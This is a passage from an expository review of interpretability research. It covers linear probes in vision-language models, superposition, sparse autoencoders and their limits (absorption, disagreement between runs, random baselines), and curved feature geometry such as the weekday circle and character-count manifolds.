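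The probes were right 100% of the time in the encoders of all three models, but they were less accurate in the language layers. In Llama 3.2 their accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer without reaching the encoder's level, in LLaVA-OneVision it fell sharply and stayed low, and in InternVL3 it remained fairly high. InternVL3 also answered most accurately, getting 91.5% of positions right, compared with 63.9% for Llama 3.2 and 41.9% for LLaVA-OneVision. When the researchers wrote the true coordinates into the models' reasoning, the two weaker models improved substantially on most tasks. Tartaglini and colleagues concluded that the main problem was passing information from vision to language.

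Results from the encoder and language layers are not directly comparable because the probes read different inputs. The encoder probes read every image patch at once, about two million numbers in Llama 3.2, while the language probes read only the tokens of the written question. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 also pass image tokens through their language layers, and those tokens may have retained information about position.

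Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, studied image tokens in LLaVA-OneVision and two other models. At each layer, every image token has a vector called a value, which later tokens can copy. The researchers tested whether these values show which patches belong to an object, a task called segmentation. In LLaVA-OneVision, performance improved up to layers 14 and 15 of 28 and then dropped steeply. The best values did better than the adapter's output on all six tasks tested, so the language model refines the visual information before losing it. However, the vision encoder did even better on three of the six before it was trained jointly with the language model, which suggests that joint training worsens performance on some tasks.

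Liu and colleagues also used the values to answer questions directly. In one test, the task was to pick which of two pictures has the same artistic style as a third. They averaged each picture's values and chose the closer match, without training a probe that could have memorised the answers. This method was right about 81% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. On a third of the questions, the method was right and the model was wrong.

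Information missing from one layer may also reappear in a later one. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala et al., 2025) studied how vision-language models identify parts of animals and people, such as an ear or a tail. The researchers applied the model's output layer to the activation for each patch to see which words scored highest. A patch of fur is hard to identify as an ear without the rest of the cat, so the model has to combine information from different patches. When the researchers blocked patches from sharing information in the language model alone, little changed, because the encoder had already combined it. When they blocked sharing in the encoder alone, the language model largely compensated. The parts became much harder to identify only when they blocked it in both.

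### Information that does not reach the answer

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used pairs of pictures such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. When asked to count legs or other parts, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, was right about 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. For the edited pictures, it usually repeated the number it had given for the ordinary version. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports a similar effect with classic visual illusions, where many models keep the same answer after an edit to the picture makes that answer wrong.

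Zhou and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to predict the true count from the last token of the question. In about half of the cases where the small model gave the familiar number, a reliable probe at some intermediate layer favoured the true one. For a larger version of the model, the figure was 62.5%. These probes had hidden layers, so they may have computed part of the count themselves, and testing every layer makes it more likely that at least one probe favours the true count by chance.

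Their intervention is more informative. They ran the small model on the ordinary picture, but at one layer replaced the last token's activation with the one from the edited picture. They then measured how much this raised the score of the edited picture's true count relative to the score of the familiar count. Replacing the activation after the final layer raised it by 0.301 on average, which is the edit's full effect on the model's output. Replacing it just before layer 27 raised it by only 0.067, and just after layer 27 by 0.223. Nearly all of the increase between those two points came from attention, the step in which a token copies information from other tokens.

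The model may still use information from before layer 27, because after a replacement in a middle layer, later layers can still read the ordinary picture from its own tokens and overwrite the change. The result is consistent with the decisive information staying elsewhere until attention brings it to the last token, which would also explain how Liu and colleagues could find usable visual information in the middle layers' image tokens. So far, though, Zhou and colleagues have shown this causally only in the small model.

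In Sophon, the failure seems to occur at the very end, when the model chooses its answer. Gazak and colleagues asked four open models which way the red points should move to line up with the blue ones. Linear probes at the position where the model gives its answer could tell left from right with 80–86% accuracy at every layer, including the last, but the models chose between the two words more or less at random. LLaVA-NeXT could do the reasoning, since its accuracy on the simplest version of the task rose from 41% to 85% when it received the points as written coordinates.

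A model chooses its next word by comparing the final activation with a vector for each word, so the direction that matters for choosing "left" over "right" is the difference between those two words' vectors. The probe's direction was 81–88 degrees away from that difference, so information along it had almost no immediate effect on the choice. The angle was just as large after extra training had taught the models to answer well, so it does not by itself explain the earlier failure. The probe's direction carries the information, but it need not be the direction the model uses.

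The extra training also shows which layers needed repair. Retraining only the last few layers of the language model achieved between −3% and 17% of the possible gain, while retraining only the layers before them achieved 96–102%. Training left the encoder almost unchanged. The failure seen at the output therefore starts in the language model's earlier layers, which do not put the information into a form that the last ones can use. Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they replaced layers of their small model with retrained ones. Replacing three to five of the last layers helped a little, and the improvement was largest when the replacements reached 14 to 20 layers back from the end.

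All four studies find visual information that the model fails to use. In LLaVA-OneVision, Tartaglini's probes lose much of this information in the language layers, while the Sophon probes can read it to the end of the model. The probes' tasks differ enough to explain this. Sophon's probes chose between left and right, while Tartaglini's had to identify which of 64 positions held a particular shape and colour. A model could easily keep left-right information and lose the exact position of each object. The two studies also probed different tokens. Showing a real conflict would require the same probe on the same tokens and images.

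These failures occur mostly in fairly small open models. Three commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 77–83% on Sophon, compared with 47–52% for the open models. GPT-5 got every position right on Tartaglini's plots. Outsiders can't probe the activations of commercial models, so it is unclear whether these models represent position differently or just make better use of similar representations.

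### One reading from three formats

Suppose a scene contains a single dot in column 3 and row 5 of an eight-by-eight grid. A picture-like code could use 64 numbers, one for each cell, with a 1 where the dot is and 0 everywhere else. A word-like code could use 16 numbers, eight for the columns and eight for the rows, with a 1 for "column 3" and a 1 for "row 5". A third code could be the pair (3, 5).

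A linear probe can read the column from any of the three codes. For the picture, it adds up the eight cells in each column, and for the word-like code, it uses the first eight numbers. For the pair, if the column is 3, it can give column k a score of 3k − k²/2, which is 4 for column 2, 4.5 for column 3 and 4 for column 4, so column 3 scores highest. All three probes could be 100% accurate, so their accuracy would not reveal which code the network used.

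Leaving some positions out of a probe's training images can narrow the possibilities. If no training image had a dot in column 3 and row 5, a probe on the 64 cells would fail when a dot appeared there, because it had no examples that used that cell. A probe on the word-like code would succeed, because it had been trained on column 3 and row 5 separately. Tartaglini and colleagues held out some combinations of coordinates in this way, and their encoder probes still scored 100%. This is evidence against a strict cell-by-cell representation, but not against a looser one in which each dot also leaves a faint trace along its whole row and column.

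Tartaglini and colleagues learned more about the layout by swapping patches between two plots while the model ran. In the first encoder layer, swapping only the patches that contained the points always changed the answer as predicted, though a swap that early amounts to editing the picture. In deeper layers, swapping those patches worked less often, and swapping the whole layer worked better than swapping either those patches or all the others. The information had spread across patches, so single patches no longer stood for single points as neatly as Fodor's Picture Principle requires. This change was not visible in the probe results, which in Llama 3.2 were 100% accurate at every encoder layer that feeds the language model, from the fourth to the last.

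## Whether activations separate into word-like units

The parts of an activation may stand for properties, as words do, even if they do not stand for parts of a scene. One component would mean "red" and another "square", and each would have the same meaning in every activation that contained it. Researchers first looked for such components in single neurons, and later in directions that a program learns from the activations.

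### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

A neuron is the part of a layer that computes one of the numbers in an activation. Some neurons behave rather like words, such as those in image classifiers that detect curves (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). Many others respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. In large language models, neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare.

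Elhage and colleagues explain this with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation h is a sum of features, each with its own direction:

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₘdₘ

Here d₁ is the first feature's direction and x₁ is its strength, which is zero when the feature is absent. A feature's direction need not line up with any single neuron. In the earlier two-number example, the direction for red was (0.6, 0.8), so red raised both numbers, and a feature with a different direction could also raise both.

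A layer with n neurons has room for only n orthogonal directions, meaning directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks exceed this limit through superposition, which means representing more features than the layer has dimensions. In this hypothesis, the features can't each have their own neuron, but their directions are nearly orthogonal, so measuring along one picks up little of the others. The features are also sparse, meaning that few are active for any one input, so the small overlaps rarely add up to much. Near-orthogonality is easy to achieve in large activations. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of only about 0.016.

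Elhage and colleagues studied when superposition occurs by training tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, in a pentagon. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

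### Three features in a plane

The simplest crowded case has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. A later layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction.

| Active features | Activation | Reading of a | Reading of b | Reading of c |
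|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Networks commonly replace negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU. When a is active alone, this turns the readings into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When a and b are active together, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, so both appear at half strength. Doubling the readings would not reliably fix this, because a and b at full strength with c at half strength produce the same activation as a and b at half strength without c. If all three are fully active, they cancel out, and the input appears to contain none of them.

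Sparsity makes such collisions rare. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with at least one active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, that share rises to more than half.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) defines interference as any non-zero dot product between two feature directions, and treats only positive interference as harmful. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, so each active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading before it applies ReLU, but this also lowers the active feature's own reading from 1 to 0.69.

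### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of this kind, it should be possible to recover the directions from a large enough collection of activations. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with two steps:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder E has one row for each entry in a dictionary, and computes how strongly that entry is present in the activation h. These strengths make up the list z. The decoder D has one direction for each entry. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to give ĥ, a reconstruction of h. The lists b and c are adjustable constants. Training adjusts all four to make this loss small:

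loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second part penalises the total strength of the entries, which favours using few of them. A larger λ gives a sparser description and a worse reconstruction. The activation (2, 1), for example, equals 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6), so a dictionary with those two directions could rebuild it perfectly with strengths of 2 and 1, for a penalty of 3λ. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty just by making its directions longer and its strengths smaller. TopK versions drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the strongest entries.

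Researchers run a language model on a large body of text and collect its activations at one layer. They then train the autoencoder on those activations without specifying what it should find, and leave the language model unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, which took about twelve hours on one processor. For the small model Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, each dictionary had 73,728 entries.

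The entries have no names, so researchers collect the passages that activate an entry most and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. A second model then checks the description by using it to predict which new passages will activate the entry. Accurate predictions show that the description captures when the entry activates, but the network might still make no use of the entry.

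Researchers test that with interventions, in which they change some of the strengths in z, rebuild the activation, put it back into the running model and look at the output. In one test, they take a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replace some of the strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the edit works, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

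### The founding results

Bricken and colleagues (2023), at the AI company Anthropic, applied the method to a one-layer language model and found entries for DNA sequences and legal language, among many others. One team member rated 162 features taken from neurons and from the dictionary, and found those from the dictionary substantially easier to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) reported similar success with other small models. In 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4, and Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, both much larger models.

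One of the entries in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they raised the entry's strength far above its normal range, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge. Goh and colleagues (2021) had earlier studied CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and found a single neuron that responded to the actress Halle Berry. Neurons in CLIP could also respond to drawings and written words.

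A component that responds to both a bridge's name and a photograph of it is like a word in that its response does not depend on viewpoint. However, the rest of the activation may still record the angle of the photograph, and responding to a thing in several forms does not show that the component combines with others by rules, as words do. These results made it reasonable to hope for a complete vocabulary of a network's features, and most work since then has tested whether one can be found.

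### Entries that split and entries with gaps

Many dictionary entries split into several when the dictionary is made larger. If activations had a fixed vocabulary, a larger dictionary should add the missing words and leave the others unchanged. Bricken and colleagues found that an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three in a larger dictionary, for letters, for digits and for encoded text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate entries for words that begin with a capital L and with a lowercase l. They do not consider splitting a serious problem when the new entries are as easy to identify as the old one. English also has both general and specific words for the same thing, such as "dog" and "poodle".

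Chanin and colleagues were more concerned about general entries with unexplained gaps. In Gemma 2 2B, one entry seemed to represent "starts with S" and was active for most such words, but not for "short". Instead, an entry for forms of the word "short" was active. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the direction for "starts with S" as the first entry's was, but it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting this entry to zero reduced the model's ability to give the word's first letter more than changing any other entry did. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the part of the entry's direction that matched "starts with S". They call this absorption, because the specific entry has absorbed the general feature.

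The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "short" by two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Two separate entries reconstruct the sum with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs it with strength √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. Since the word "short" always starts with S, the combined entry is always correct, and the general "starts with S" entry can stay inactive for that word.

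Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four features and four dictionary entries. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only in the presence of another. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested on language models, and it was more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries. A label such as "starts with S" is therefore unreliable, and looking at the entry's strongest examples would never reveal the problem.

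### Dictionaries that disagree

Fodor's canonical decomposition divides a sentence into one particular set of constituents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use "canonical" in a similar sense, for a unique and complete set of units that cannot be divided further. They tested whether dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, met this standard.

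One test of completeness involved moving entries from a dictionary of 1,536 into one of 768. The larger dictionary had 657 entries with no close counterpart in the smaller one, and adding such entries generally improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions. The smaller dictionary had therefore missed some information entirely, not just grouped it more coarsely.

A second autoencoder was trained on the 49,152 directions of a still larger dictionary to test whether entries could be divided. It described each direction using about four of 2,304 components. An entry for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into components for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of an entry's components, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the components accounted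 for only 55% of the variation among the directions. The second autoencoder also had to be sparse, so its components may be no more basic than the entries they replaced.

Dictionaries of the same size also differ from each other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder rows and the decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. For the language model Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, only 30% were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one of them matched nothing in the other eight. Some of the unmatched entries had good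 labels, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Agreement depends on the method. Autoencoders with the penalty shown above agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used this penalty with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% of entries shared. The most frequently active entries tended to appear in every run. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew, which counts against the idea that there is a real vocabulary and each run finds a different sample of its rarer words. If that were so, agreement should eventually rise as dictionaries become large enough to hold the whole vocabulary. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features the model uses. They also mention that some features may not be directions, in which case different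 runs could approximate the same feature with different sets of directions.

Leask and colleagues also still consider dictionaries useful, and suggest choosing a size to suit the task. This is sensible for finding a pattern in a model's behaviour, but it does not help determine how many separate units an activation contains, because the researcher chooses the number.

### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

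Good labels do not show that a network has learned meaningful units, because networks with random weights can produce them too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. In many cases, especially with the larger models, the labels predicted the entries' activity about as well as for the trained models. As a check, the researchers also gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the labels then did little better than chance.

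A network with random weights still turns the same word into similar activations each time, and that regularity may be enough for a dictionary to pick up. The entries from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract. The label scores did not reflect this difference, because a label like "the word 'short'" makes an entry's activations easy to predict whether the network is trained or random. Heap and colleagues stress that entries from trained networks may well be meaningful, but they object to using average label scores as proof. Bricken and colleagues had also compared trained and random networks, and found a clear difference in scores for their one-layer model.

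Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised the dictionary. They started with random directions and allowed training to move each one only a little way. These restricted dictionaries scored almost as well as ordinary ones on several standard tests:

| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
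| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a property from dictionary entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restriction still let the directions change considerably. Each had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. Turning that far gives it a component of 0.6 along a feature that was originally at right angles to it. Training the directions does matter, because when the researchers fixed them completely, the share of variation reconstructed fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. But fixed directions did as well as trained ones in one comparison of how well a single entry predicts a property (0.70 for both). With tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any property by chance.

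The same team also built artificial activations whose true features they knew. They put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, four kinds of autoencoder each reconstructed 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all frequent ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. This is a harsh test, because fitting so many features into 100 dimensions causes much more interference than in a real language model. Even so, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally frequent, while a close variant called BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

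### Comparisons with simple probes

When researchers already know what they are looking for, a linear probe often works better than a dictionary. Chanin and colleagues trained probes to identify the first letter of a word, and no autoencoder's entries did as well. The entry for "starts with S" reached 0.81 on a scale where 1 means no missed words and no false alarms. In 2025 interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that probes were also better than dictionary entries at detecting harmful requests, and they gave work on dictionaries a lower priority.

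Peng and colleagues (2025) defend the method in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe needs labelled examples of a property someone has already thought of, whereas a dictionary may contain properties nobody has thought of. This is a good reason to keep using dictionaries, and the comparisons with probes do not count against it. But a dictionary entry can suggest a useful hypothesis without being one of the network's own units.

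### What people see in dictionary entries

Most of these scores come from language models that judge labels. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) studied an image classifier and used human judges instead. For each of 80 neurons, they took the 300 images that activated it most. They then split the activations for those images into ten directions and kept the one that was most often the strongest. They found the directions with a technique related to sparse autoencoders, in which neither the directions nor their strengths can be negative.

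In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a direction, nine that barely activated it, and two new images. The participant then chose which new image belonged with the strongly activating ones. A random guess would be right half the time. The researchers recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed their checks.

| Experiment | Neurons (% correct) | Dictionary directions (% correct) |
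|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| Both sets of images from similar categories | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| With artificial images added | 74.1 | 80.0 |

In the first experiment, if the weakly activating images were all of monkeys, a participant could rule out a new picture of a monkey without knowing what the other images had in common. The second experiment addressed this by matching the images' categories, though the researchers could not match all of them closely. The directions still had an advantage, which was greater in deeper layers. Setting a direction to zero also generally reduced the network's score for an image's category more than setting a neuron to zero did, except in the earliest group of layers.

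This is fairly good evidence that directions are less ambiguous than neurons, at least in this network. Colin and colleagues point out that people can group images correctly without understanding what unites them, so the experiment measures how alike the images look. The experiment does not test whether each property has its own direction, because participants would do just as well with a direction that responded only to yellow trams seen from the side as with one that responded to yellow.

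### Does each property have its own vehicle?

The entries in a dictionary depend on the penalty as well as on the network, so being able to change one entry and leave the rest alone does not show that the network passes the separability test. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, because a single entry for "blue square" incurs a smaller penalty than two entries for "blue" and "square" (1.41 against 2, by the same arithmetic as before). The larger dictionary makes the network look holistic even if it represents colour and shape separately.

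A researcher can learn more from reconstruction than from the list of entries if she chooses the entries herself. Suppose a network is holistic and uses nine directions at right angles, one for each combination of colour and shape. If she describes each activation as a constant plus one part for its colour and one for its shape, even the best choice of parts leaves an error of 4/9 of the activation's squared length. If the network instead adds a colour direction to a shape direction, the same description is exact. An autoencoder can use whatever entries lower its loss, so it does not make this comparison.

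In Chanin's experiment with "short", the network was more word-like than its dictionary. A probe found a single direction for "starts with S" that worked across many words, including "short", and the model depended on that direction to give the word's first letter. The dictionary's sparsity penalty hid this separate representation by dividing the direction between a general entry and a specific one.

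The edits that change the network's answer for Paris's country to Japan, while leaving its answer for the language as French, also suggest some separability. But they typically change a selected group of dictionary entries together, and the nearly random dictionaries worked just as well. The edits therefore probably work because of how the activations are arranged, which many different dictionaries can exploit. Their success is not evidence that any one entry is the network's symbol for a country.

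*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Hume's observer needed to see a black globe and a white cube to distinguish the white globe's colour from its shape. Similarly, if every white thing in the data were a globe, a dictionary could have a single entry for both properties, whether or not the network represented them separately.

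## Features that form curves and regions

A sparse autoencoder decomposes every activation into a sum of separate directions, even if the network arranges related values along a curve. The best-studied example is the days of the week, which are seven distinct values, like words, but follow one another in a cycle, like positions on a dial.

### The days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped dictionary entries that had similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, one group placed the seven days in calendar order around a circle. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, the position of day α is

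(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

This puts Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Two numbers are enough to represent the whole week, but the first is not enough alone, since Tuesday and Sunday share it. Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible, because no choice of axes splits it into two independent features or into features that never occur together. Their example of a feature that does split is the latitude and longitude of a place.

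Seven detectors, one for each day, can describe the same circle. Each detector takes the dot product of the activation with its own day's position, subtracts 0.62 and replaces negative results with zero. The positions of neighbouring days have a dot product of 0.62, so each day activates only its own detector.

| Position on the circle | Two coordinates | Monday detector | Tuesday detector | Other five |
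|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter of the way to Tuesday | (0.97, 0.22) | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Halfway to Tuesday | (0.90, 0.43) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

The detectors work like words for the days of the week, but together they also locate every point between the days. The same activations can therefore be described either continuously or in a word-like way. The continuous description needs only one rule, that every 51.4 degrees adds a day, much like the rule for Greenberg's orderly dial. The word-like description needs seven rules and omits the calendar order, even though that order is a real property of the activations.

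A sparse autoencoder tends to produce detectors regardless of which description suits the network better. If its entries pointed along the two axes, it would need strengths of 0.62 and 0.78 to rebuild Tuesday, for a penalty of 1.40. If one entry pointed straight at Tuesday, the penalty would be only 1.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 31 and 29 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" The researchers replaced the activation for the day with an average activation plus the position of a different day, which they calculated from the formula. In early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. The models therefore use the circle to identify the day in the question, though this does not show that they add days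 by moving around it. GPT-2 has a similar circle but answered only 8 of the questions correctly.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues found that the activations for the days of the week clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with none in between. To test whether the gaps could represent intermediate times, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The activations moved slightly towards Sunday for the first and towards Tuesday for the second, as expected if the circle represents continuous time.

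Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the circle is seven separate states. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the days in Llama 3.1 8B, then moved the activation along it at a constant speed. When they did this in layer 2, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering in layer 28, close to the output, produced smoother changes, as Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) had reported. But a change that late affects the next-word probabilities almost directly, so a smooth response there is weak evidence that the model represents intermediate days.

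They also tested what the gaps between days might represent. For sentences that gave an hour and a day, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. The hour shifted the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by a similar amount. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by about a minute. Moving the activation the same distance outside the plane, along the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

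Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", also left the gaps between days empty. They moved the activation from one day towards the centre of the circle instead of around it to the other day. In ordinary web text, the days looked widely scattered until the researchers subtracted what all seven had in common in each context. This removed most of the scatter and left seven clusters.

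The experiments with hours are strong evidence against the idea that the weekday circle represents continuous time. The sensitivity results are less conclusive, because the output scores for the day names account for much of the step-like pattern. Days are also separate units in the calendar, so a network could represent them as seven states and still represent temperature or colour continuously. Gupta and colleagues did not test temperature or colour.

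### Counting characters along a curve

Much of the text that language models learn from has a fixed line width. To predict where a line will break, a model has to count characters, although it receives only tokens. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. A space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, which is too long.

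In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. A linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly, even though the counts don't lie along a single direction. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, on which the model would have trouble distinguishing counts, and a separate direction for each count, which would use up 150 dimensions.

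Ten dictionary entries cover the curve in overlapping ranges. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges are wider at higher counts. Usually two entries are active at once, and their strengths indicate where the count lies between them, as with the weekday detectors. Together the ten entries reconstruct the curve quite closely, with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues call this relationship between the entries and the curve a "duality of features and geometry".

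The model uses the curve to decide when to break a line. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the average for a different count, the decision changed. Removing the count's dimensions strongly affected the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break.

Parts of the attention mechanism compare the count with the line width, which has its own curve, by rotating one curve so that it lines up with the other at a fixed offset. The dot product of the two is then large when only a certain number of characters remain. Describing the same comparison in terms of dictionary entries takes many separate interactions. Kozak defined a format by its elements and the operations that apply to them, so a rotation that works along the whole curve is evidence that the format is continuous, which the shape of the curve alone could not provide.

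### How dictionaries break up curves

If many properties lie on curves, a dictionary of single directions may be the wrong tool for finding them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, start from a model of activations that they call an additive mixture of manifolds. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface with a position for each value of a property. An activation is then a sum,

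x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

where m₁ is a position on the first manifold, f₁ converts that position into a vector, and only a few manifolds contribute at a time. The activation for "a hot Tuesday" might be one point from a temperature curve plus one from the circle of days. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that networks satisfy this equation. They use it to work out what a sparse autoencoder would do if they did.

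In the best case, called capture, a small fixed group of entries describes the whole manifold, just as two coordinates describe a circle. In tiling, each entry responds to its own part of the manifold. Dilution is a messier form of tiling in which many overlapping entries are active at each point and no small group describes the whole manifold.

They tested these possibilities on artificial data. They made 48 manifolds of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, placed them in a 128-dimensional space and added a few together for each data point. They then trained autoencoders with 512 entries and varied how many could be active at once. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active entries. The manifolds broke up across unrelated groups of entries when fewer could be active, and became diluted when more could. They could still recover the manifolds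 by looking for entries whose activity depended on each other, including pairs in which one entry tended to be inactive when the other was active.

Llama 3.1 8B has many such curved structures. Bhalla and colleagues gave the model sentences that differed mainly in one property and plotted its layer 19 activations. Ages and temperatures lay in order along curves. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around the bowl and lightness along it.

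To test whether the model uses these structures, the researchers gradually moved activations from one value to another. The output changed smoothly in tasks such as describing a temperature in words or naming a colour from its computer code. They also report smooth changes between Wednesday and Thursday, but the probability of "Thursday" can rise steadily without the model representing any day in between, so smoothness alone proves little. Temperature is a better test because 15 degrees does lie between 10 and 20.

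All five autoencoder designs they trained on Llama spread the curves over many more entries than the number of dimensions required. To represent years, most designs used some entries that responded to the last digit, and so became active for every tenth year, and others that responded to the decade. Written numerals represent a year in the same way, so a smooth sequence of years ended up with a rather symbol-like description. This may be partly because the model reads years as digits.

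Bhalla and colleagues think curved features explain several of the earlier failures of sparse autoencoders. Dictionaries trained from different starting weights may differ because a curve can be tiled in many equally good ways. Changing a single entry may have erratic effects because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. A single entry may also be hard to label because only the whole group has a clear meaning.

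This fits well with Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that some features may not be directions. But curved features cannot be the whole explanation, because Chanin and colleagues produced absorption with artificial features that were all single directions. Korznikov and colleagues also used single-direction features, and most of their autoencoders missed nearly all of them. Curved features also shouldn't always make runs disagree. If the weekdays form seven tight clusters, different runs should tend to find the same seven entries, whereas on an evenly filled circle each run could place its first entry at any point.

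### What a dictionary finds in an image model

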